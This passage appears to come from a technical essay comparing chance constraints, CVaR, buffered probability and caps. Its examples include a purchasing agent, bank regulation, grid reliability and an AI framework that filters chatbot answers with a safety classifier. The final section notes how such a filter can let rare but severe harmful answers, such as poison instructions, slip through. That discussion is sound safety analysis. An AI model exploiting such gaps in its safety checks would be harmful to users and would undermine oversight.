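Plan A fails by only $1,000, which shows how strict the cap is. Any plan that exceeds the $10,000 limit in the full 1% of cases allowed will fail, however small the excess. A plan can exceed the limit and still pass only if each dollar above $10,000 is offset by a dollar below $10,000 elsewhere in its worst 1% of cases.

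Rearranging the formula shows how the cap relates to the integrated chance constraint. CVaR is at most b when some level t satisfies

E[(L − t)⁺] ≤ ε(b − t)

This is an integrated chance constraint that starts counting at t instead of b. If t is zero, the average loss, with gains counted as zero, can be at most $100. If t is negative, the allowance is larger, because gains inside the worst 1% then offset losses. The trader in the earlier example gained $1 million except for a one in 100,000 chance of losing $1.009 billion, and had a CVaR of exactly $10,000. The bet's average excess over $10,000 is about $10,090, a hundred times what the company's integrated chance constraint allows.

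Some researchers use CVaR only as a convenient substitute for a chance constraint, and for them its sensitivity to severity is a nuisance. In *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming*, Jiang and Chen (2026) note that CVaR is the tightest approximation that replaces the 0-or-1 score with a convex function, but that it can still rule out good plans. They multiply L − b in each future by a factor of at least 1, which changes the CVaR but not the chance constraint, because the same futures violate the limit. Plan D, for example, is $10,000 under the limit in almost every outcome, and counting that margin as about $100,100 offsets the disaster and makes the plan acceptable. Jiang and Chen prove that suitable factors recover the best plan under the chance constraint, provided that this plan stays strictly below the limit with a probability of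 more than 1 − ε. Finding the best factors is NP-hard. The method is useful for someone who wants to limit only the probability of a violation, but it removes CVaR's protection against severe losses.

### Buffered probability

Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures*, propose a measure that accounts for severity but is still a probability. The buffered probability of exceeding b is the probability of the tail whose average equals b. This tail is built by starting with the worst outcome and adding the next worst until the average falls to b, and the buffered probability is the total probability of the outcomes included.

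In plan A, 1% of outcomes lose $11,000, which is more than $10,000. Including another 0.1% of outcomes with no loss brings the average down to $10,000, so the buffered probability is 1.1%. Plan C's is 2.2%. Plan D has a violation probability of only 0.001%, but bringing the average down from $100 million to $10,000 takes almost another 10% of harmless outcomes, so its buffered probability is 10%. Plan E's is 17.3%. Plan B loses an average of $1 million over all outcomes, so no tail has an average as low as $10,000, and its buffered probability is 100% by definition.

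Royset and Byun (2021), in *Gradients and Subgradients of Buffered Failure Probability*, use an equivalent formula for any plan that can exceed the limit:

buffered probability = the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of E[max{0, γ(L − b) + 1}]

The expression inside the average scores each loss. The score is zero for small losses, then rises in a straight line, reaching 1 at the limit and continuing to rise above it. It is never below the chance constraint's 0-or-1 score, so the buffered probability is never below the ordinary violation probability. For plan A, the best γ is 1/10,000. With that γ, outcomes with no loss score 0 and a loss of $11,000 scores 1.1, so the average is 1.1%.

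*Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues, 2021) explains that limiting the buffered probability to ε is equivalent to capping CVaR at b, so the two constraints accept the same plans. The advantage of the buffered probability is that engineers used to failure probabilities can read it easily. It also ranks plans that CVaR treats alike, such as A and C.

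The ratio of the buffered probability to the ordinary one depends on the tail of the distribution. Chaudhuri and colleagues give a ratio of about 2.72 for an exponential distribution. For a Pareto tail with index a, the ratio is (a/(a − 1))^a, provided the Pareto shape extends far enough below the limit. This ratio is about 3.4 at a = 3 and 14 at a = 1.1.

Rockafellar and Royset compare two designs for a structure that must carry a load of 100. Both have an average strength of 150 and a failure probability of 0.0429%. The first design's strength is normally distributed, and it has a 0.0263% chance of falling short by more than 2. The second can never fall short by that much, because its strength is always at least 98.4. Their buffered probabilities are about 0.113% and 0.096%. The measure favours the safer design only slightly, because even a normally distributed strength rarely falls far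 below the load.

The buffered probability can also fall when a loss is only partly covered. If an insurer covered plan B's guarantee until the company stood to lose only $20,000, the buffered probability would fall from 100% to 2%, while the violation probability would stay at 1%. But the buffered probability starts to fall only when the loss is below $1 million. It is 100% for any larger loss, so minimising it would give no reason to reduce a loss from $100 billion to $1 million. This makes no difference when the buffered probability is used as a constraint, since all such plans fail it.

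### A disaster diluted inside the tail

Suppose the supplier offers one more guarantee, plan F, which costs the company $100 million with probability one in a million and otherwise costs nothing. Its average excess over $10,000 is $99.99, just within the $100 limit. Within the worst 1% of outcomes, the company has a one in 10,000 chance of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing, so the plan's CVaR is exactly $10,000. Its buffered probability is exactly 1%, so plan F satisfies all three constraints.

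CVaR averages losses over the tail, just as an expectation constraint averages them over all outcomes. If a plan loses S dollars with probability p, where p is at most 1%, and nothing otherwise, its CVaR is pS divided by 1%. Capping CVaR at $10,000 therefore requires pS to be at most $100. For plans of this kind, the cap is an expectation constraint with d lowered from $1,000 to $100, so it still allows a loss ten times as large if that loss is a tenth as likely.

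Plan A fails the CVaR cap because it might cost $11,000, while plan F passes even though it might cost $100 million. Raising the cap to $11,000 would let A and C pass, but it would not exclude F.

As with plan D, whether plan F is acceptable depends on whether the company could survive the loss. The limits apply to each plan separately, so an agent that signed 10,000 independent guarantees like plan F would give the company a 1% chance of losing at least $100 million.

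The company could instead average over a smaller share of outcomes. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that CVaR equals the plain average when the share includes every outcome and approaches the worst case as the share shrinks to zero. The table shows values between these extremes for plan F.

| Share of outcomes averaged, starting from the worst | Plan F's CVaR |
|---|---|
| All | $100 |
| 1% | $10,000 |
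| 0.1% | $100,000 |
| 0.01% | $1 million |
| One in a million | $100 million |

With a share of 0.1% and the cap still at $10,000, plan F would fail. But the same guarantee with a probability of one in ten million would pass, so the company would only have changed how rare a disaster must be for the constraint to allow it.

The general result on convex scoring functions also allows the company to square the excess before averaging, which penalizes large losses more than proportionally. If the company then takes the square root to convert the score back to dollars, plan A scores $100 and plan F scores $99,990. A plan that goes $10,000 over the limit 1% of the time would score $1,000, so a $1,000 limit on this score is comparable to the $100 limit on average excess. Plans A and C pass and the other four fail. Under this rule, a loss ten times as large must be about a hundred times as rare,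 as under the risk manager's utility function that Armstrong and Brigo proposed. A $100 million loss is still acceptable if its probability is one in ten billion.

### When the average is infinite

All these measures need the loss to have a finite mean, which Royset and Byun assume throughout, and the squared version also needs a finite variance. In the earlier coin-tossing example, the average loss in a violation was infinite, so the average excess and the CVaR are infinite too, however rare the violation is. Rejecting such a plan is cautious, but the constraints reject it whether it goes wrong 1% of the time or once in a trillion times.

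Even with a finite mean, the profit lost by using a CVaR cap depends strongly on how heavy the tail is. Blanchet and colleagues found that replacing a chance constraint with a CVaR cap is asymptotically optimal with light tails but suboptimal with heavy ones. Asymptotically optimal here means that the replacement sacrifices almost no profit at very small tolerances, such as 10⁻⁵ for the failure of a 5G network or 10⁻⁹ for some bridges and aircraft.

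"Suboptimal" here means worse for a planner who cares only about the probability of a violation. One who also cares about severity would see the lost profit as the cost of smaller failures.

### Adding a cap

Of the constraints considered here, only a worst-case cap rules out a $100 million loss at any nonzero probability, however small. Suppose the company decides it could survive a loss of at most $1 million, and requires L ≤ $1 million in every outcome. Plans A and C pass, and plans B, D, E and F fail. If the company also keeps the chance constraint, only plan A passes.

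With the combination, at most 1% of outcomes exceed $10,000 and none exceeds $1 million, so the average excess is at most 1% of $990,000, or $9,900. This is 99 times what the integrated chance constraint allows. Between the limit and the cap, the chance constraint still does not limit the size of a violation, so an optimiser can choose a solution with large violations in that range.

In the earlier insurance example, the agent faced 1,000 equally likely futures. Twenty contained a $15,000 late delivery, and ten contained a $2 million bankruptcy. The agent could buy insurance at fair prices. The table shows the cheapest way to satisfy each constraint.

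| Constraint | Premiums | Largest possible remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | $100 | $2 million |
| Chance constraint and $1 million cap | $10,100 | $1 million |
| Average loss at most $1,000 | $19,300 | $1 million |
| Average excess at most $100 | $19,900 | $110,000 |
| CVaR at most $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

With the cap, the agent buys only enough insurance to reduce the ten bankruptcies to losses of $1 million each. Under the CVaR cap, the cheapest solution reduces all 30 losses to $10,000, which leaves no violations. These results make the averages look better than plan F does because every future in the example has a probability of at least 0.1%, so a low probability can't dilute a large loss much.

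Whether a plan meets a cap depends on which outcomes the planner lists. If the planner leaves out a one-in-a-million default as too unlikely, plan F appears to lose nothing and passes. If the planner lists everything, probably no plan passes, since almost any contract could lead to a ruinous lawsuit or fire. In practice the planner leaves out outcomes below some probability. The cap then works like a chance constraint with a higher limit and an unstated tolerance, and it doesn't limit how bad the omitted outcomes can be.

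The company can avoid some of this difficulty by restricting what the agent may sign. If every contract must limit the company's liability to $1 million, contractual losses stay within that cap however likely a default is, as long as courts enforce the clause. The company would still need another constraint for losses below the cap. Limiting the average excess to $100 would be reasonable, since together with the cap it allows A and C and rejects the rest.

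The final table applies each constraint to all six plans, with b set to $10,000 and the worst 1% as the tail. A tick means the plan satisfies the constraint.

| Constraint | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when the plan goes wrong | $11,000 | $100 million | $11,000 | $100 million | $1.9 million | $100 million |
| Violation probability at most 1% | 1% ✓ | 1% ✓ | 2% ✗ | 0.001% ✓ | 0.1% ✓ | 0.0001% ✓ |
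| Average loss at most $1,000 | $110 ✓ | $1 million ✗ | $220 ✓ | $1,000 ✓ | $901 ✓ | $100 ✓ |
| Average excess at most $100 | $10 ✓ | $999,900 ✗ | $20 ✓ | $999.90 ✗ | $1,890 ✗ | $99.99 ✓ |
| Root of average squared excess at most $1,000 | $100 ✓ | $10 million ✗ | $141 ✓ | $316,000 ✗ | $59,800 ✗ | $99,990 ✗ |
| CVaR at most $10,000 | $11,000 ✗ | $100 million ✗ | $11,000 ✗ | $100,000 ✗ | $189,100 ✗ | $10,000 ✓ |
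| Buffered probability at most 1% | 1.1% ✗ | 100% ✗ | 2.2% ✗ | 10% ✗ | 17.3% ✗ | 1% ✓ |
| Loss never above $1 million | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Chance constraint and $1 million cap | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Average excess limit and $1 million cap | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

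## When limiting only the probability is defensible

Constraints that account for severity usually need a figure for how much a plan loses when it fails. A planner may have good reason to limit only the probability if nobody has that figure, if the records are too sparse to estimate it, or if the loss would be the same for every failure.

### Harm that nobody can price

Tong and colleagues favour chance constraints for rare disasters, such as cascading blackouts, bridge failures, market crashes and pandemics, because the harm from such events is often difficult or even impossible to estimate. An engineer can work out the load at which a bridge column buckles, but the harm that follows depends on how many people are on the bridge, how quickly help arrives and what value somebody puts on a life, which isn't really for the engineer to decide.

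Limiting the probability of failure may be better than limiting the average size of the violation when a larger violation does no more harm. An engineer can calculate the excess stress on a column, but a column loaded 1% beyond its strength collapses just as completely as one loaded 20% beyond it. A cap on the average excess stress would give the second collapse twenty times the weight of the first, and could even favour a design that collapses more often by smaller margins.

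However, a planner who limits only the probability of collapse still values the harm implicitly, by treating a collapse at rush hour as no worse than one at four in the morning. This matters because traffic is also the load on the bridge. Protecting against the heaviest traffic takes the most steel, so the cheapest design that meets the constraint tends to fail when the most people are on it.

A planner who cannot put a dollar cost on failures can often still rank them by severity, and a ranking is enough to set separate tolerances. Aviation regulators do this for the systems on large aircraft. Their guidance allows a failure with "major" effects about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in ten million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. But as with the purchasing company's three nested limits, all failures in the top category count the same, however bad they are.

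### Failures that are all alike

Limiting only the probability is enough when every failure produces the same loss M. The average excess over the limit b is then (M − b) × P(L > b), so capping it at β is the same as imposing a chance constraint with a tolerance of β/(M − b). For example, if every violation cost the purchasing company $20,000, its $100 cap on the average excess and its 1% chance constraint would allow the same plans.

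Limiting only the probability of failure is defensible when all failures are about equally bad, as they are when any failure ends the process. A space probe that loses power is lost whether it was short by one watt or by fifty. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, make a similar point about medicine. They study how to choose a sequence of interventions, such as treatments for a patient or overhauls for an engine, when the total resources used must stay within a budget. Because a patient either survives or does not, averaging over the worst outcomes gives no information beyond the probability of death. Kim and Jang therefore put their risk limit on the resources used.

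For the resource limit, they recommend choosing a constraint based on whether the harm grows with the size of the overrun. A maintenance crew that exceeds its budgeted hours by three shifts causes much the same administrative trouble as one that exceeds them by one, so the planner should limit the probability of an overrun. Harm from cumulative exposure does grow with the size of the overrun, so in that case they recommend conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes.

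This also works when failures are only roughly equal in cost. If every failure costs between $1 million and $2 million, a planner who compares two plans by their failure probabilities misjudges their relative average harm by at most a factor of two. If the costs range from $11,000 to $100 million, as they do for the purchasing agent's plans, the error can be as large as a factor of about 9,000.

Failures can be equally bad for one party and not for another. Once a company with limited liability is bankrupt, its shareholders lose no more if it owes another $100 million, but its creditors do. To justify limiting only the probability, failures must also be equally bad under every plan the optimiser might choose. A company whose past failures were all late deliveries might reasonably conclude that its failures are alike, but if an agent then finds a supplier who wants a debt guaranteed, a failure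 could leave the company owing that debt.

Treating all violations alike can also make a limit too strict. In one of Kim and Jang's tests, on simulated sepsis patients, the budget was 12 treatments and the allowed probability of exceeding it was 20%. The chance constraint reduced survival by 26.6 percentage points compared with the best strategy whose average use stayed within the budget. If a thirteenth treatment costs about as much as the twelfth, the constraint gives up far too much survival for the treatments it saves.

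### What a clean record proves

Records of whether a limit was broken are often easier to obtain than records of the damage, and they are enough to bound the violation probability. Suppose the company has carried out n independent plans of the same kind without a violation. If the violation probability were p, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the violation probability is at most 3/n, which is 1% after 300 plans without a violation. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

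The calculation requires no assumptions about the size of losses. No similar bound exists for the average excess, because 300 trials would probably miss a very rare disaster like plan D's, however large the loss.

The company can bound the average only if something else caps the loss. With a cap of $1 million, each violation exceeds the $10,000 limit by at most $990,000, so 300 clean trials show that the average excess is at most about $9,900. Lowering that bound to $100 would take about 29,700 clean trials.

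When violations do occur, an estimate of the tail average depends on a few of them. In 1,000 trials, the worst 1% consists of ten observations, and the largest loss may exceed the other nine combined. The table shows how much more data the company would need to halve the typical error of each estimate when the loss has a Pareto tail.

| Tail index a | Violation probability | Tail average |
|---|---|---|
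| 3 | 4 times as much | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 4 times as much | 8 times as much |
| 1.1 | 4 times as much | About 2,000 times as much |
| 1 or less | 4 times as much | No amount is enough |

When the tail index is below 2, the variance is infinite, and one new observation can shift the average substantially even after years of data. The estimated violation probability doesn't have this problem because each observation counts only as a 0 or a 1.

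This is a strong argument for counting violations, but it weakens as the tolerance shrinks. The company would need three million trials without a violation to establish that the violation probability is at most one in a million. Tong and colleagues note that the number of samples an optimiser needs is proportional to 1/ε, which becomes impractical at tolerances such as 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁰. Their method avoids sampling by assuming that the uncertain quantities follow a mixture of normal distributions. The estimated probability then depends on an assumed tail, much as an estimated tail average does.

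Tangri and Calliess compare the estimates that a learning system would use during training. For a yes-or-no count over N runs, the variance divided by the square of the true probability p is about 1/(pN). With 1,000 runs and a probability of 1%, the typical error is therefore about 31% of the probability itself. At a probability of 0.01%, it is more than three times the probability. Tangri and Calliess prove that estimates of CVaR deteriorate in the same way as the tolerance shrinks. (They assume that the costs which enter each estimate vary only by a bounded amount relative to their average, which sets aside the heaviest tails.)

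Their alternative, the Cantelli bound, uses the mean and variance of the cost over all runs. Its error depends on the fraction of runs with nonzero cost, so it stays stable at small tolerances if most runs have some cost, as when a robot uses up its battery. It would not help much with plan D or plan F, whose cost is almost always zero.

They also trained systems on three simulated tasks, with a tolerance of 2% for exceeding the cost limit. The table shows the percentage of 30 training runs that met the tolerance on average over the second half of training.

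| Constraint used in training | Walking robot with a battery budget | Robot avoiding hazards | Crossing an icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of violations | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| CVaR | 0% | 87% | 53% |
| Cantelli bound | 100% | 87% | 87% |

The method that counted violations directly was the least safe, even though the tolerance was a violation probability. The Cantelli method was safer partly because it is more cautious, and this caution reduced its performance. On the walking task it earned a reward of 81, compared with 203 for counting. Counting is easy, which is a good reason to check a finished plan against a chance constraint, but a poor reason to train a system on the count.

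The rule of three also assumes that the company chose the plan before looking at the plan's record. An optimiser that searches many plans for a clean record will tend to find lucky ones. With 17 candidates, the 95% bound on the chosen plan's failure probability rises from 3/n to about 5.8/n, so the company would need roughly 580 clean trials of each candidate to show that this probability is at most 1%.

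Kim and Jang make a similar correction when comparing 17 policies for sending notifications, using data from a 349-participant trial of an app that helps people drink less. Setting the tolerance at 20% guaranteed only that the true probability of exceeding the notification budget was at most about 30%. The correction grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, so adding more candidates increases it only slightly.

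### A tolerance that somebody can choose

A probability is a practical thing to limit because people know what it means. Kim and Jang describe the chance of a budget overrun as something an operator can "state in advance and be held to". They contrast it with a common safety margin, which requires the average cost plus some multiple of its standard deviation to stay within the budget. Nobody can say what a multiple of 0.25 or 0.5 means in practice without testing it.

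They also compare a chance constraint with a CVaR limit that uses the same budget and tolerance. At a tolerance of 20%, the chosen strategies exceeded the budget with these probabilities:

| Simulated setting | Chance constraint | CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Tumour treatment | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Intensive care | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Engine maintenance | 6.0% | 1.2% |

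The overrun probability under the chance constraint also falls short of 20%, probably because most of these settings offer only about 20 strategies. As the tolerance rises, though, the probability gets closer to it, peaking at 75% to 91% of the tolerance, whereas under CVaR it never exceeds 31%. Kim and Jang conclude that a CVaR tolerance needs separate calibration in each setting.

That is inconvenient, but the table compares overrun frequencies, which CVaR was not designed to match. When Kim and Jang compare the two rules at the same overrun probability, the outcomes differ by less than 0.6 percentage points in the three medical settings. CVaR does 4.9 points better in the maintenance setting, almost entirely because of a single choice at one budget. A planner who calibrates a CVaR limit would therefore lose very little in these tests.

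A familiar unit can also make it hard to see what the probability refers to. Kim and Jang give the example of a patient who has a 50% chance of needing treatment at each of two stages. Under one strategy the patient needs either both treatments or neither, and under another the stages are independent. The average total is one treatment in both cases. With a budget of one treatment, the first strategy exceeds the budget half the time and the second a quarter of the time. With ten stages and a budget of nine, those probabilities are 1/2 and 1/1,024. A manager who sets a tolerance for each stage therefore specifies very little about the total.

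### Why bank regulators moved to a tail average

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, used value-at-risk (VaR) for decades before dropping it as its main measure of market risk. Under the 1996 rules, a bank could use its own model to calculate the ten-day loss that its trading positions would exceed with a probability of 1%. That figure helped determine how much capital the bank had to hold. The Committee first proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the banking name for CVaR, in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012).

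A second consultation, the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), gives the reasons for replacing VaR with expected shortfall. VaR could not capture "tail risk", and the old rules had given banks an incentive to take it on. Expected shortfall accounts for both the size and the likelihood of losses beyond a threshold. The Committee also moved the threshold from 99% to 97.5%, so that banks average their losses over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. It expected the new threshold to capture a level of risk broadly similar to the old one.

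For a normal distribution with a mean of zero, 99% VaR and 97.5% expected shortfall are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. They diverge as the tail gets heavier.

| Loss distribution | 97.5% expected shortfall divided by 99% VaR |
|---|---|
| Normal, mean zero | 1.00 |
| Pareto tail, a = 5 | 1.04 |
| Pareto tail, a = 3 | 1.11 |
| Pareto tail, a = 1.1 | 4.8 |

Plan B, the debt guarantee, has a 99% VaR of zero. But it loses $100 million in two fifths of the worst 2.5% of outcomes, so its expected shortfall is $40 million. The change from VaR to expected shortfall therefore has little effect on banks with ordinary risks and a large effect on those with rare, severe ones. Plan F, which has a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss, has an expected shortfall of only $4,000.

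The Committee also expected the new measure to be more stable and often less sensitive to extreme observations. This is consistent with the argument about heavy tails because the two measures use different thresholds. In a year of about 250 trading days, 99% VaR depends on roughly the third-largest loss, while 97.5% expected shortfall averages roughly the six largest. At the same threshold, expected shortfall would usually be less stable than VaR.

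As of August 2026, the Basel Committee's chapter *Internal models approach*, in force since January 2023, still requires banks to calculate expected shortfall every day at the 97.5th percentile. The standard binds banks only after national regulators put it into their own rules, and some have been slow to do so. The EU and the UK, for example, postponed the market-risk part beyond 2025.

Under the same chapter, banks must base the figure on the worst 12-month period for their portfolio, from a history that goes back at least to 2007. They measure losses over ten days and may use overlapping periods. A year contains only 25 ten-day periods that don't overlap, and 2.5% of 25 is less than one, so the tail average for a whole bank may come from a single ten-day period.

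The Committee does not use expected shortfall for every risk. When a bank has too little data to model some source of risk, it must use a stress scenario instead. If the supervisor rejects the scenario, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss, which is a worst-case rule. The risk that a bond issuer defaults has its own charge, which still uses VaR at 99.9% over one year. So the rules keep a pure probability measure for defaults, the kind of loss that plan B produces.

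### Rowe's objection

David Rowe, who wrote a column for *Risk* magazine for 16 years, has opposed the change since 2012 because of doubts about what anyone can know about the tail. In *Risk Management Beyond VaR* (2013), he describes how analysts fit a theoretical distribution to a limited sample and then use that distribution's tails to make claims about the real process. Following the writer Nassim Taleb, he considers this reasoning invalid and dangerous.

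The objection applies especially to expected shortfall. A bank with a few years of daily data has seen losses around its 99% VaR, but expected shortfall averages all losses beyond that point, including ones larger than any the bank has seen. It may therefore look more complete than VaR while relying more on guesswork.

Tangri and Calliess used the mean and standard deviation of the costs in two of their simulated tasks to calculate how often the costs would exceed the limit if they were normally distributed. The actual frequency was about two million times higher for the walking robot and about 30,000 times higher for the robot avoiding hazards.

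But their example concerns a probability, so it also counts against anyone who estimates VaR by fitting a distribution. And a regulator that declines to estimate the tail still has to decide how much capital a bank needs. Under VaR, the figure for plan B is zero, a much worse guess than most estimates of the tail would be. Rowe's argument seems to me to support adding stress scenarios and outright caps more than going back to VaR. In October 2015 he still called the change "wrongheaded and potentially dangerous" but thought it might have some benefit, according to his list of *Risk Magazine Articles*.

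### Testing a forecast of the tail

Supervisors also need to know whether a bank's risk model works. The Basel Committee still uses VaR to test the bank-wide model, even though expected shortfall now determines how much capital the bank must hold. The test compares each day's loss over the past 12 months with the model's 99% VaR for that day, and counts a larger loss as an exception. A correct model produces about two and a half exceptions a year.

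*In-depth introduction*, an article in *Risk* magazine, notes that some people found it odd to keep the VaR test. One reason for keeping it was a result by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting, whose *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) examines which quantities allow a fair comparison of forecasts. A supervisor could penalize each forecast once the actual loss is known and then compare the average penalties. The comparison is fair if the quantity's true value always has the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call a quantity "elicitable" if a penalty rule with this property exists.

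The 99% VaR is the forecast that minimizes the average penalty under a simple scoring rule. The rule gives 99 penalty points for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast, and one point for every dollar by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by a dollar removes 99 points when the loss is above it and adds one point when the loss is below. These effects balance on average when the probability of a loss above the forecast is exactly 1%, which is the definition of 99% VaR.

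Gneiting showed that no such penalty exists for expected shortfall. Two of the purchasing company's plans illustrate why. Over the worst 1% of outcomes, plan F and a plan that always loses exactly $10,000 both have an expected shortfall of $10,000. If a coin toss decides which plan to carry out, then within the worst 1% of outcomes there is a one in 20,000 chance of losing $100 million, and otherwise the loss is $10,000. The expected shortfall is therefore about $15,000.

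Suppose a suitable penalty existed. A forecast of $10,000 would have a lower expected penalty than $15,000 for each risk separately. The expected penalty for the coin toss is the average of the expected penalties for the two risks, so $10,000 would also have the lower expected penalty there. But $15,000 is the right forecast for the coin toss, so the penalty would reward the wrong one.

Forecasts of expected shortfall can be tested, although some commentators concluded otherwise. Fissler and Ziegel proved in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle* (2016) that a suitable penalty exists if the bank forecasts VaR and expected shortfall together. Roughly, once VaR has fixed where the tail begins, expected shortfall is an ordinary average of the losses in it, and averages are elicitable. A supervisor who wants to check one bank's model without ranking it against another can also compare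 the losses beyond VaR with the average the bank predicted.

The shortage of data is a more serious obstacle. If the model is correct, about six losses a year fall in the tail beyond the 97.5% threshold. When the tail is heavy, the average of six losses is a poor estimate of the true average, whichever penalty the supervisor uses. Counting exceptions is a cruder test, but it gives a clearer result about how often losses exceed the threshold.

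### One day in ten years

Electricity planners have long used a standard that counts failures without measuring how severe they are. In much of North America, they aim for enough generating capacity that demand exceeds supply on no more than one day in ten years, on average. Under BAL-502-RF-03, a planning standard for part of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic states, the planner calculates the probability, for each day of the year, that supply will fall short at the hour of peak demand. These probabilities must add up to 0.1.

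The sum is the expected number of days with a shortage, where each day counts as 0 or 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of any shortage in a given year is at most 10%. The calculation does not depend on how much power is missing.

Two hypothetical grids each have one shortage in ten years. The first is 100 megawatts short for one hour, and the second is 10,000 megawatts short for 70 hours. The grids are equally reliable if the planner counts occasions, but the second has three or four times as many days with a shortage.

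Planners can instead use expected unserved energy, the average amount of electricity that customers want but do not receive. It adds up the average excess of demand over supply across all hours, so a limit on it is an integrated chance constraint. The first grid's figure is 10 megawatt-hours a year and the second's is 70,000. Australia's National Electricity Rules limit expected unserved energy in each region to 0.002% of the energy demanded in a year. For a region that uses 200 million megawatt-hours, the limit is 4,000 megawatt-hours, so the first grid would pass and the second would fail. But because the measure is an average, the second grid would also pass if the same disaster came only once every 175 years.

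In February 2021, Texas had an outage like the second grid's when extreme cold disabled power plants and the gas supply that fed them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the grid reliability organisation NERC investigated it in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021). At the worst point, the grid operator, ERCOT, had ordered cuts of 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. The state health department later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

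Utilities normally share out a shortage by briefly cutting power to one neighbourhood after another. In 2021 the shortage was so large that many utilities could not rotate the cuts, so the same homes went without heating for days. The harm per megawatt-hour was therefore probably far greater than in a brief outage, and even expected unserved energy would have understated it.

Blaming the one-day-in-ten-years standard for the disaster would be unfair. Texas used it as a planning target and did not require anyone to meet it. Planners also had not expected so much equipment to fail at once, so a calculation of expected unserved energy based on the same assumptions would not have revealed the danger either.

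The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted a new reliability standard for the ERCOT grid in August 2024. It has three parts:

- **Frequency:** shortages must occur no more than once in ten years on average.
- **Duration:** a shortage must last less than 12 hours.
- **Magnitude:** the power cut off in any hour must be less than utilities can safely rotate.

ERCOT tests the standard by simulation, and the rule allows a small stated share of simulations to exceed the duration and magnitude limits, so these limits are also chance constraints. The commission responded to a severe failure by adding probability limits at higher thresholds, much as the purchasing company did with its limits of $100,000 and $1 million.

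The magnitude limit is well chosen because it marks the point where a shortage goes from an inconvenience everyone shares to one that leaves some people without power for days. Engineers can locate that point without putting a price on a blackout. The duration limit is cruder because a simulated 13-hour outage counts against it as much as a 130-hour one.

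## Probability limits and cost limits in AI systems

The purchasing agent's losses are measured in dollars, but much of the harm an AI system can do has no agreed unit. Examples include insults, leaked passwords and instructions for making a poison. A developer who wants to limit such harm must first score it. Some developers label each answer as harmful or not and limit the probability of a harmful one, which is a chance constraint. Others train a model to give each answer a numerical cost and then limit the average cost or the tail of the cost distribution. Whether a limit controls severity therefore depends on both what the score measures and the form of the constraint.

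### Keeping harmful answers below a chosen rate

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, add a chance constraint to an existing AI model. A user could require, for example, that fewer than 1% of a chatbot's answers be harmful. The chatbot version has four steps:

1. The language model writes 16 candidate answers to a prompt.
2. A smaller model, the safety classifier, labels each candidate harmful or harmless.
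3. The system calculates how likely a candidate with that label is to be harmful in fact, using a separate set of answers with known labels.
4. It discards candidates whose probability of harm exceeds the tolerance and treats the rest as equally good. If none remain, it replies, "Sorry, I can't answer this question."

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of all answers are harmful, and that the classifier passes 95% of the harmless test answers and 5% of the harmful ones. The probability that an answer it passes is harmful is then

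(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.58%

which is within a 1% tolerance.

The test answers also influence the classifier's training, so it may do better on them than on new answers. Kim and colleagues correct for this by treating an answer as borderline if a small change in the classifier's output would change its label, and counting borderline answers against the system. In the example, the classifier might pass anywhere from 3% to 8% of harmful answers and as few as 90% of harmless ones. The upper bound on the probability of harm is then 0.008/0.813, or 0.98%, which is only just low enough. Kim and colleagues prove that the bound holds if the allowance for borderline cases is large enough and the test data closely resemble what the system will face in use.

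They tested the framework on three tasks and report how many times fewer violations it produced than earlier methods with similar performance.

| Task | What counts as a violation | Largest reported reduction in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Planning production of four goods | Making a product when demand for it is low | 28 times |
| Steering a simulated robot to a goal | Entering an unsafe area | 140 times |
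| Answering questions with a small language model, OPT-1.3B | Giving a harmful answer | 3 times |

In the planning and chatbot tests, the violation rate stayed below the chosen tolerance. The robot's collision rate fell below one in 10,000, which none of the competing methods achieved. Reaching that rate required ten million labelled examples. When the tolerance was strict, the chatbot gave more helpful answers than simple filtering did.

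These guarantees limit only how often violations occur. In the planning task, making one unit of an unwanted product counts the same as making a thousand. In the chatbot task, the permitted 1% could be rude remarks or working instructions for a poison. Kim and colleagues observe that even rare failures can be catastrophic, but their remedy reduces how often failures happen, not how severe they are.

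The classifier is trained only for performance, because the constraint already deals with safety. This could make the problem worse. If a detailed answer to a dangerous question is both more useful and more harmful than a vague one, training favours letting the detailed answer through. This link between reward and severity leads an optimiser to choose severe failures.

The framework itself accepts any number of constraints, each with its own tolerance, and its labels can have more than two values. A developer could therefore separate mild, serious and catastrophic answers and allow catastrophic ones only once in a million answers. Like the purchasing company's nested limits, these constraints would still treat everything in the worst category alike.

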